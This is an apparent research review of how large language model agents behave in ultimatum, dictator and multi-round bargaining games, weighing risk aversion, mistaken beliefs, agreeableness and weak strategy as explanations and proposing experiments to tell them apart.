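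Telling a model that it already had money lowered its ultimatum offers in nine cases out of ten, by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 and by 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The other effects were smaller. Maximin doesn't predict this, because savings don't change which offer is safe. Inequality aversion doesn't predict it either, because a player who counts her savings is further ahead and should give more.

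Ordinary risk aversion can explain why wealthier proposers offer less. A proposer who maximises the square root of her total wealth is nearly indifferent between offering 30% and 40% of a 200-rupee pie if she starts with nothing. If she already has 493 rupees, she prefers 30%, because a rejection no longer leaves her with nothing. If risk aversion is the reason, the effect should disappear for a 200,000-rupee pie, where 493 rupees hardly matter, and when the model plays dictator, because a dictator's offer cannot be rejected. The main regressions assume the same wealth effect at every stake and cover only ultimatum offers, so they test neither prediction. People in the Indian experiment showed no significant wealth effect.

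The prompt's wording affected offers at least as much as wealth did. A second instruction to respond as a human, placed just before the answer, raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by about 21.

### Newer models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. GPT-5 mini also made low offers in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, but Polachek and colleagues found that GPT-5 offered 45%, so the company that made a model is a weak predictor of its offers.

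These offers are not directly comparable with one-shot offers, because most of the games in Affonso's study ran for ten rounds and the model saw the full history each time. In a ten-round game, a proposer loses at most a tenth of the total from one refusal and learns something about the responder's threshold. An expected-value player has good reason to start low and raise the offer after a refusal, while a maximin player would stay at the safe amount. We would therefore learn more from the order of a model's offers than from their average. In addition, the most advanced models played only against fixed programs, with one trial for each combination of game and program.

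Affonso included a dictator game but doesn't report its results separately, so we can't tell how much of a 40 to 50% offer is due to fairness. There is a hint in another of the games, where both players name a demand at the same time and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the pie. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41%, so two of them playing each other would leave at least 18% of the pie unclaimed. Demanding less than half makes sense if a player expects the other to demand more than half, but it could also come from reluctance to claim an equal share.

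### Which offers fit which player

Offers of a few percent fit an expected-value player who is sure that the responder will accept anything. That belief is usually wrong about people, so such offers are more likely to reflect a bad forecast than a taste for gambling. Offers of about 20 to 40% fit an expected-value player with realistic beliefs about people and a mildly cautious player equally well. The best candidates for this pattern are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which offered more when the other player could refuse, but still less than half.

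An offer of half fits maximin only if the same model keeps the money when nobody can refuse. None of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested showed this pattern consistently. GPT-5 came closest with the 2,000-rupee pie, where it gave 13% as a dictator and offered 43% as a proposer. But with the 20-rupee pie it gave 46% as a dictator, so the risk of rejection isn't needed to explain its offer of half.

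Offers well above half fit neither a player who protects a guaranteed minimum nor one who maximizes expected value, unless the proposer holds bizarre beliefs about the responder. These offers come mainly from Mistral and the two Llama models. A designer shouldn't treat them as extreme caution, because a cautious player accepts a lower average payoff to protect a minimum, and these offers reduce both.

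Neither Araujo and Uhlig nor Polachek and colleagues told the proposer how likely each offer was to succeed, so their results can't separate the proposer's beliefs from its caution. Stating the odds would separate them and let the experimenter set the safe offer somewhere other than half. Suppose the responder is a program that always accepts 35% or more of a $100 pie, accepts 20% of it 98% of the time, and rejects every other offer below 35%. An expected-value player offers $20 and averages $78.40, while a maximin player offers $35 and keeps $65 for certain. A model that offers $50 is splitting evenly out of habit, or out of fairness to a program that can't benefit from the money. Choosing $35 over $20 implies a ρ of about 0.05 or more, which is well beyond mild caution. Changing the responder's outside option would shift the odds less artificially, but the proposer would then have to work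 them out itself.

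## Accepting and rejecting offers: a choice without risk

A responder who is offered $20 out of $100 knows that accepting pays $20 and rejecting pays nothing. The worst case of a sure amount equals its average, so a maximin player, an expected-value player and everyone in between accept. An outside option doesn't change this. A seller with a standing offer of $6,000 from a dealer turns down a final bid of $5,800 and takes one of $6,200, however cautious he is.

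Responders' decisions therefore can't show which of the two player types fits an LLM agent, but they can test whether the agent's own payoffs affect its choice at all.

If refusal pays nothing, an agent that rejects a positive offer isn't maximising its own payoff. It may have a social preference or care about self-respect, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that rejection is then rational. It may instead be repeating a memorised account of how people play, or it may not be responding systematically to the payoffs.

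### Reproducing the human curve

Early work tested whether models reject the offers that people reject. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, first released in 2022, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) gave five OpenAI models a story in which one named person offers another part of $10. The story stopped at "decides to", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" as the next word. They repeated this for every whole-dollar offer and 10,000 pairs of names.

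The largest model followed the human acceptance curve closely. It nearly always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate. But the largest model accepted $2 about 60% of the time when a woman offered it to a man, and about 20% of the time when a man offered it to a woman. The payoffs were identical, so something else caused the difference, presumably how the training text portrayed men and women.

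This experiment measured how well a model predicts other people's decisions, not how it plays for itself. The model's training data also almost certainly included descriptions of the game. To address this problem, Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of their other three experiments, but not of the ultimatum game.

The wording of a prompt can also set the threshold for rejecting offers. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, used GPT-4's answers to train a simulated responder. When they told GPT-4 to impersonate "a human called Jerry", the responder rejected offers below about 20%. When they described Jerry as someone who "cares a lot about fairness", the responder rejected unequal splits. Albayaydh and Zhao summarise several studies in which models rejected low offers unless prompted to be purely rational maximisers.

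These results don't show whether a model is acting on a preference or repeating a learned answer, because rejection always pays nothing. The responder prompts in *BehaviorBench* (2026) and in the study by Zhang and colleagues have the same limitation. A model that names a minimum of $1 may have worked out that any money is better than none, or it may be repeating the textbook answer, while one that names $30 may care about fairness or may be repeating findings from the experimental literature.

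### Making rejection pay

The solution is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer earns less. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this in SILICA, a set of five game environments for comparing LLM agents with people. In the altered ultimatum game, the pie is 100 points and a responder who rejects an offer gets a sure 40. Responders should now reject anything below 40 and accept anything above, but a script based on human experiments would still put the boundary at about a third of the pie.

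The two rules lead to different choices only for offers between roughly 30 and 40 points. In the original design, each model played both roles, and seven of nine models never received an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed schedule of offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each. Twelve open-weight models played this schedule twice, receiving nothing for rejecting an offer the first time and 40 points the other.

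The table appears to list the highest offer each model typically rejects, so the profitable boundary in the altered game is 37.

| What the boundary did when rejection paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Landed where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill 7B (37) |
| Moved up | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Moved down | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral 7B (50 to 45) |
| Appeared for the first time, near the human value | Qwen3-32B (none to 30) |
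| Stayed where it was | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Never appeared | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

R1-Distill, the only model in the group trained to reason before answering, rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when it could have had a sure 40. Over the whole schedule, accepting everything in the altered game earns an average of 32.2 points, compared with 41.7 for always taking the larger sum, and neither maximin nor expected value can explain this loss.

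Bin Tareaf describes the two models in the "moved up" row as going only part of the way. That description fits Qwen3-14B, but Qwen2.5-7B seems to have done better, because a responder who rejects an offer of exactly 40 still gets 40.

### Why an average rejection rate misleads

In the altered game, a responder that always takes the larger sum rejects six of the nine offers, or 67%, if it accepts the tie at 40. A responder that ignores the payoffs and rejects two thirds of the offers at random has the same average rejection rate.

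Even counting the choices that fit the payoffs can mislead. A responder who rejects everything gets at least six of the nine offers right, which is above the twelve models' median score of 61%, and earns 40 points per game, close to the maximum. Rejecting everything earns nothing in the ordinary game, yet Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5-7B rejected nearly every offer there. Researchers need the rejection rate at each offer, under at least two sets of payoffs, to tell a responder who follows the payoffs from one who rejects everything.

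Similarity to people in making offers is also a poor guide to how well a model responds to them. Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests, which require positive evidence that a model is close to the human average. For ultimatum offers, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the model's mean and the human mean of 40% had to lie within plus or minus five percentage points. Only Qwen2.5-14B passed, but as a responder it became willing to accept much lower offers when rejecting them became more profitable.

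### Recall, or concern for the proposer

Bin Tareaf calls Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised boundary. It accepted offers of 33 and 37, which paid 7 and 3 points less than rejecting them, so its boundary between accepting and rejecting matched the human literature instead of the payoffs. The conventional human threshold is only approximate. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites one study with an average threshold of 33% and another in which 81% of people accepted a split of 85 to 15.

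If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, concern for the proposer's payoff could also explain these choices. Suppose a responder values each point for the proposer at an eighth of a point for herself. In the ordinary game she accepts everything. In the altered game, accepting x points is worth x + (100 − x)/8 to her and rejecting is worth 40, so she accepts anything above 31.4. She rejects 30 and accepts 33, as Qwen3-32B did.

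Inequality aversion can produce a partial move like Qwen3-14B's in the same way. Taking 40 points while the proposer gets nothing is also unequal, which makes rejection less attractive. With Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, a responder accepts x, for offers up to half, if

$$x \ge \frac{100\alpha + 40(1-\beta)}{1+2\alpha}$$

If α and β are both 0.55, her threshold is about 26 in the ordinary game and about 35 in the altered one. On the fixed schedule, her highest rejected offer rises from 25 to 33, as Qwen3-14B's did. Qwen3-14B's responses could therefore reflect a consistent social preference, even though they look like a half-finished calculation.

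For Qwen3-32B, recall still seems more likely, because the model behaved similarly in another game. In a repeated game where cooperating gave a higher payoff in every round, it cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the standard version of this game, but here the model had nothing to gain by defecting. However, whether a model could name a game when asked didn't predict how it behaved.

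A better test would pay the proposer 60 points after a rejection. Rejecting would then give both players the same payoffs as accepting an offer of 40, so selfish, generous and inequality-averse responders would all switch at 40. The researcher could also vary the sure amount, for example by lowering it to 15 and paying the proposer the other 85. All three kinds of responder would then start accepting at 15, while a model relying on a memorised boundary would still switch near a third of the pie.

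The responder's decision could distinguish maximin from expected-value play if rejection led to a gamble. Suppose rejecting pays 80 or 10 points with equal probability, and the proposer gets the rest of the 100. A selfish maximin player accepts any offer above 10, while a selfish expected-value player accepts only offers above 45. For a selfish player with a ρ of 0.05, the threshold is about 23.

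### Small models, and what larger ones do

All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The result for reasoning comes only from R1-Distill, which its developers trained to imitate a larger model and which completed only some of the experiments. Bin Tareaf also switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so Qwen3-8B might well reject 10 points with that mode on. The analysis plan set cutoffs in advance for what counts as following the payoffs in three other games, but apparently set none for the ultimatum game.

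We also don't know how much these thresholds would change with the prompt. In the games where Bin Tareaf could test this, presenting the same information differently significantly changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changing the content did so in 56 of 111. For example, swapping the order of two listed actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The order of "accept" and "reject" might matter too, but each version of the ultimatum game had only two runs, and the main outcome measured was the proposer's offer.

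Nobody seems to have given the largest 2026 models the same schedule of offers. The nearest evidence is *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), in which nine models bargained over supply contracts. Failing to agree paid zero, and the prompt told both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max never accepted a loss when each played against itself. The 1,440 negotiations between these three models produced three loss-making contracts, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

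The weakest model from each company did much worse. Negotiations ended in a loss for one side 36.2% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% with Qwen2.5-14B, but only 2.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before answering. Sellers faced no risk, since they only had to check that the payment covered their costs. Buyers faced uncertain demand and made most of the mistakes. Caution can't explain these mistakes, because a cautious buyer would be even less willing to sign a contract that loses money on average.

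*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. Five parties voted on proposals, and each had a guaranteed payoff if there was no deal. The table shows the share of agreements in which a party accepted less than its guaranteed payoff.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 45.9% | 0.0% |
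| GPT-5.4-Mini | 67.8% | 14.7% |

This is the best evidence that reasoning itself matters, because the other comparisons also differ in which model was used. It fits a 2024 result, which *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites, that agents that reasoned better played the ultimatum game more as theory predicts and less as people do. Voting tests this less directly than a two-player offer, though, because one party's vote may not decide the outcome.

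These studies show that stronger models can usually avoid accepting too little when the prompt states their alternative. They don't show whether such models would reject a small gain out of fairness. In a negotiation with several rounds, an agent may refuse a profitable offer because it expects a better one.

### What people think an agent should reject

If an agent acts for someone, its rejections cost that person money, but people don't seem to object to this on principle. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,505 people in the United States how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible split of a sum of ten. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought others believed.

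Niszczota and Antoniou predicted that people would find it less acceptable for an LLM to reject an offer than for a human to do so. Overall, the ratings for the two didn't differ significantly (p = 0.17). For offers of 0 to 2, rejection by an LLM scored about 0.1 lower on a scale from −1 to 1, but the differences weren't significant after correction for multiple tests.

When an LLM made the offer and a human responded, participants thought it more appropriate to reject offers of more than half the money than when a human had made them. They may have considered such offers unfair to the person the LLM represented. The survey asked what is socially appropriate, so it doesn't show whether people would want their own agent to turn down $20 for them. A designer still has to ask the person whose money is at stake whether the agent should take the larger sum or refuse unfair offers.

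## Negotiation over several rounds: concession, delay and breakdown

Unlike a responder in the ultimatum game, a player in a longer negotiation doesn't know exactly what she will get if she rejects an offer, because she can reply with a counteroffer. If the car seller refuses $6,300, the buyer may offer $6,600 in the next round, or walk away and leave her with the dealer's $6,000. Refusing is a gamble, so a maximin player and an expected-value player can respond differently to the same offer.

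### What caution costs

John Nash's 1950 solution is the standard prediction for how two bargainers divide a surplus. It selects the split that maximizes the product of the two players' gains in utility. Attitudes to risk affect the split because they shape those utilities. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) recounts that the solution gives each side half when both lose equally from disagreement.

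Let the surplus be 1. A risk-neutral player gets y and values it at y. The other player gets 1 − y and values it at (1 − y)^r, where r lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller r means more risk aversion. The solution maximises

$$y\,(1-y)^r$$

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 1/y = r/(1 − y), so

$$y = \frac{1}{1+r}, \qquad 1-y = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

Both sides get half the surplus if r is 1, but the cautious side gets only one third if r is 0.5, as it is for the square-root player in earlier sections. In the car sale, the dealer's minimum is $6,000 and the buyer's maximum is $7,000, so the surplus is $1,000. A square-root dealer facing a risk-neutral buyer gets $6,333 instead of $6,500.

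This is because the cautious side is less willing to risk a breakdown. If the two are about to settle at $500 each and one considers holding out for another $20, the risk-neutral buyer would accept up to a 3.8% chance of losing the deal. The square-root seller would accept only 1.9%, so she gives way first. At $667 for him and $333 for her, both would accept a risk of about 2.9%, and neither can push the other any further.

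The cautious side's share approaches zero as r does, and a maximin bargainer is at that limit. If she refuses an offer, she may end up with only her outside option, because the rules allow the other side to refuse everything afterwards. She therefore takes the first offer that beats it, even $6,001, and should settle very quickly. A model that repeatedly rejects offers better than its outside option isn't playing maximin.

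When a model bargains against itself, both sides are equally cautious, and the product of their utilities is largest at an equal split however cautious they are. Many studies use this kind of self-play, so their splits can't show how cautious the model is.

An agent that closes every deal but earns little is not necessarily risk averse. A seller who settles for $6,050 may be afraid of losing the sale, but she may also wrongly believe that the buyer can't pay more, want to please him, or bargain badly.

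### People, models and an expected-value program

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people and language models with a program designed to maximise expected value. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players take turns proposing three swaps each, and the other two decide whether to accept. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random for the trade.

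The 216 participants played 144 games in groups of three, and their bonus depended on how much they increased the value of their chips. Qian and colleagues then ran games from the same starting positions with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every combination of values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, without planning beyond that trade, and updates the probabilities after each response.

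The table covers the three-colour games. The first column compares the surplus with the most the group could have created without leaving anyone worse off. The gains are what the proposal was worth to the player who made it.

| Group | Share of possible surplus | Proposer's gain, accepted proposals | Proposer's gain, rejected proposals | Chips given per chip received, accepted proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
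| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o matched people's total while asking for about a third as much in each accepted trade. Qian and colleagues don't give rejection rates, but they report that models usually accepted each other's proposals and that people rejected each other's more often. The Bayesian agents' proposals often failed, but these agents still created the most surplus.

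People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, which Qian and colleagues attribute to norms of fairness. A player whose proposal was rejected lost only the turn, so every profitable swap had the same worst case, and a maximin player had no reason to prefer a small gain to a large one. These results therefore don't show that the models were cautious or that people took more risks.

Both models proposed swaps that would lose them money if accepted, even though the prompt included an instruction not to. In the two-colour game, Gemini's accepted proposals cost it $0.31 on average. Ordinary risk aversion could lead a player to ask for less in order to be accepted more often, but it can't explain these proposals, because not trading would have been better both in the worst case and on average.

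Poor arithmetic may be part of the explanation. The people and the models had the same chips and rules, but when people entered a proposal, the screen showed what their chips would be worth if someone accepted it. The models' prompt only explained how to calculate this.

Qian and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the models' concessions: training on cooperative dialogue, a tendency towards risk-averse and passive answers, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes. It also doesn't show how much a model loses by conceding, because every group contained only one kind of player. If one copy of GPT-4o gives too much away, another copy receives it, and the group's total stays the same. A GPT-4o agent trading with two Bayesian agents might have done far worse.

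Both models date from May 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Qian and colleagues also tested two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. About 90% of these models' proposals traded one chip for one chip, with almost no gain or loss. Qian and colleagues call this risk averse, but models that offered one-for-one trades by default would produce the same pattern.

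*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* reviews fifteen comparisons of models with people and concludes that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play than people are. In bargaining, equilibrium play can be very unfair, so this conclusion covers very different behaviour and doesn't help much in predicting an offer.

### Supply contracts: almost always a deal, usually a late one

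The July 2026 version of Liang and Xu's supply-chain study uses newer models. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, around 80 units, or low, around 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. If they fail to agree, both earn zero.

The study covers 9,840 negotiations. In the 2,160 that form its core block, each of nine models bargained against a copy of itself. They reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and realised 95.4% of the surplus that the best possible contract would have created. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

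Delay reduced the value of a deal because the prompt set a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9 for each party and showed both parties the two figures. Liang and Xu estimate that delay destroyed 21–34% of the available surplus, depending on the discount factors. Poor contract terms and failed deals bring the total loss to 25–39%, with failed deals accounting for only about one percentage point.

The combination of high agreement and lost surplus here seems to reflect too little caution rather than too much. A maximin player would have taken the first profitable offer, but the strongest model from each company negotiated the longest, averaging 3.25 rounds. Gemini 3 Pro often opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus, which left the other side a sure gain of 8–18%. Other companies' models got 33% of the surplus when they sold to it and 52% when they bought from it, so they must often have held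 out for better terms.

The delay doesn't fit expected-value play either, at least if the agents took the discount factors into account. In one condition the buyer's factor was 0.4, so waiting until the third round reduced the buyer's profit to 16% of its original value. The buyer should have settled almost immediately on nearly any terms, but agreement took 2.63 rounds on average.

Weak strategy explains the delay better than risk aversion does. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, which is almost exactly midway between the two levels of demand and suits neither kind of buyer. In equilibrium, the seller opens with a contract that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer rejects, and bargaining ends by the second round. When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, it reached agreement faster, but the split didn't change significantly. If longer reasoning had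 made the model more or less averse to risking a breakdown, the split should have changed too, at least when only one side was affected.

### Patience as an instruction

The alternating-offers model predicts that the more patient side gets more, and the same pattern appears among people. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* cites a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid lower prices. LLM agents, however, get their level of patience as a number in the prompt.

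The models responded to the discount factors in the right direction but too weakly. When the buyer's factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, buyers received 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. With the factors reversed, they received 71%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium. Reversing the factors in the prompt therefore raised the buyers' share by 31 percentage points instead of the predicted 78. All nine models ended up closer to an equal split than the theory predicts.

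A habit of splitting evenly could explain this compression, as could a failure to work out how much impatience weakens an opponent's bargaining position. Risk aversion can't easily explain it, because both sides were the same model and the discounting was certain.

In Liang and Xu's analysis, four factors (patience, level of demand, who moves first and the model's tier) together explain only about 15% of the variation in the split from deal to deal. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total. The four factors don't include which company made the model, but in self-play buyers got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

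The person who deploys an agent can also tell it to be more or less patient than she is. Liang and Xu tested this for someone whose true discount factor was 0.9, against an opponent prompted with 0.9. As sellers, all nine models earned the most on average when prompted with the true figure, but as buyers, five of the nine earned more when the prompt made them less patient. In equilibrium, a less patient prompt should reduce earnings, because the opponent sees the figure and should offer worse terms. Here it may have helped by correcting these agents' tendency to negotiate for too long.

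Negotiations lasted 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9, and 4.02 rounds when the prompt left the discount factor out. The surplus created and the ranking of the three companies hardly changed. The agents evidently took the discount into account, but it made them settle only a little sooner.

### The opponent makes a difference

Self-play also doesn't show whether a split results from a tough buyer or a soft seller. For example, when Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus. Liang and Xu then paired the flagship models of the three companies with one another, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement.

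| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | about 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max was an unusually weak seller rather than an outstanding buyer. If it had a fixed attitude to risk, it should have done poorly in both roles. Sellers face more uncertainty because they don't know the demand, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro faced the same uncertainty and lost much less by switching to that role. Liang and Xu describe Qwen3-Max's counteroffers as passive when it was the seller, with a price set slightly above cost. A designer who had seen it only as a buyer would have badly misjudged how well it sells.

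An agent's share also depends on its skill. GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the surplus when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which kept 48% when it was the seller. GPT-5.2 held out for longer as seller and earned $931 on average, against $680 for GPT-5-mini. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the joint surplus but also took more from weaker opponents. A low share may therefore reflect a stronger opponent rather than an aversion to risk.

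Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, treated the choice of negotiator as a game. They estimated how well nine LLM variants and several simpler programs did against one another when dividing items, then looked for equilibria in which nobody would gain by switching negotiators. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

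A maximin player and an expected-value player should both concede to an opponent who will never move, as long as the offer beats the outside option. But if opponents know in advance that an agent will concede, they gain by refusing to move. In repeated cake-cutting, the cutter can similarly exploit a chooser who always takes his favourite piece.

### Bargaining against a fixed program

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of a changing opponent by having 13 models haggle over a price with a program. In its benchmark, *TERMS-Bench*, the program has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a friendly, neutral or aggressive stance. Another model puts the program's moves into words but can't change them. Each of the 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no price acceptable to both sides.

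The models other than GPT-4o-mini closed between 95% and 99.9% of the feasible deals but captured only 52–69% of the surplus. They almost never agreed in the infeasible cases, which rules out the crudest form of agreeableness, accepting any price just to reach a deal.

| Agent | Feasible deals closed | Share of surplus per deal | Share of surplus overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
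| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 54% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |

GLM-5.1 lost about one deal in twenty and Doubao almost none, but GLM-5.1 still earned nearly a third more overall. If we treat each model's share per deal as fixed, only extreme risk aversion would justify Doubao's play. A player with utility x^r would prefer Doubao's record to GLM-5.1's only if r were below about 0.15, and such a player would accept roughly $1 in place of a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 also closed more than 99% of its deals while earning much more per deal than Doubao, so Doubao could have asked for more without losing many sales. Poor judgement of the program's limits, or a habit of compromising early, is a more plausible explanation than such extreme risk aversion.

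The models' responses to the program's messages are evidence of agreeableness. Every model earned less when the messages gave honest hints about the program's stance than when they revealed little, by between 1 and 6 percentage points of the surplus. Such hints should help a good negotiator, or at worst make no difference. Zhang and colleagues observe that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their play erratic. Neither maximin nor expected value predicts this, although an agent could also have misread what the hints implied about the price.

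To find out why agents fell short, the researchers gave some of them extra information. One version of the prompt included the correct probabilities for the program's hidden characteristics, given its moves so far, and another included the characteristics themselves. The researchers compared the results with a reference policy they calculated from the program's actual rules.

Supplying the correct probabilities closed only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the reference policy. Telling the model exactly how much the other side could pay closed the rest, and it then did slightly better than the reference. Kindness is a poor explanation for the gap, since an agent that concedes out of kindness should still concede when it knows the other side's limit. Wrong beliefs are also a poor explanation, because supplying correct ones barely helped. That leaves risk aversion or difficulty in acting on probabilities,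 and this experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Knowing the limit may also help more than any amount of skill could, since even an ideal negotiator would profit from it.

For GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, about 98% of the gap remained even with full information about the program, which suggests that its strategy was weak. A simple rule that moved each offer 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit earned twice as much as the model did.

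Each model's style was stable, and agents differed from one another far more than any one agent varied between versions of the program. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with data for 831 Amazon products, the ranking of the eleven models they retested stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A designer could therefore predict a good deal about how a known model will behave in this kind of haggling without determining its attitude to risk.

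### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents bargain better when they know their opponent's priorities, as they should if their only problem is misjudging the opponent. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car on ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with 100 negotiations in each condition.

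Sellers who had the list gave way on things that mattered a lot to the buyer and little to themselves, but they didn't get much in return. A good negotiator would have traded those concessions for what she wanted most. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the ideal deal), giving the list to the seller alone raised the buyer's result from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. The share of negotiations that failed also rose from 13% to 22%.

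Wrong beliefs about the other side's preferences can't be the main explanation. Cosentino and colleagues used another model to extract beliefs from the agents' written reasoning, and found that informed buyers' beliefs were more than 70% accurate by the middle of the negotiation. Even uninformed agents worked out some of what the other side wanted.

Agreeableness explains only part of the behaviour, because it depended on the role. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers, played by the same model, tended to move away from what they thought the seller wanted. When a seller gave up her preferred vehicle model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer conceded instead. This pattern resembles Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller of supply contracts. A model may have learned from its training text that salespeople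 accommodate customers, though neither study tests that.

The opening price predicted the final price much better than the importance either side attached to price. This fits neither type of player, since the opening price should matter to them only if it reveals something about the other side. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues studied a negotiation in which any price between $225,000 and $235,000 suited both parties. People settled near $230,000. When the parties could exchange only numbers, all the models opened at $225,000 as buyers, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed their own limits early. Starting at one's own limit isn't cautious, because a sale at that price earns nothing.

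Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and ask for. Individual offers looked more sensible, but the final deals were no more efficient, and among informed agents failures rose from 13% to 20%. Planning a single trade wasn't enough to coordinate a series of them. In one example, each side proposed a reasonable exchange that got in the way of the other's.

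### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose an LLM agent is selling the car to a program and can make one last offer. The prompt gives the probability that the program will accept each price. If the program refuses, the agent sells the car to the dealer for $6,000.

| Asking price | Chance of acceptance | Average gain over the dealer | Average square root of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,100 | 1 | $100 | 10.0 |
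| $6,400 | 0.95 | $380 | 19.0 |
| $6,500 | 0.80 | $400 | 17.9 |
| $6,700 | 0.70 | $490 | 18.5 |

An expected-value player asks for $6,700, the square-root player for $6,400 and a maximin player for $6,100. If the prompt also reveals that the program values the car at $7,000, an agent that splits the difference out of habit asks for $6,500. The agent doesn't need to plan or guess the odds.

A full negotiation needs further controls. The table shows how a seller who usually settles for too little should react to four changes if only one of the explanations is true.

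| Change | Risk aversion | Wrong beliefs | Agreeableness | Weak strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One last offer, with stated odds | Still asks for too little | Asks for $6,700 | Still asks for too little | Asks for $6,700 |
| Several rounds, with stated odds in each | Still settles for too little | Does much better | Still settles for too little | Still does badly |
| Friendlier messages, same prices and stated odds | No change | No change | Concedes more | No change |
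| A certain 10% loss per round instead of a 10% risk of breakdown | Holds out for more | No change | No change | No change |

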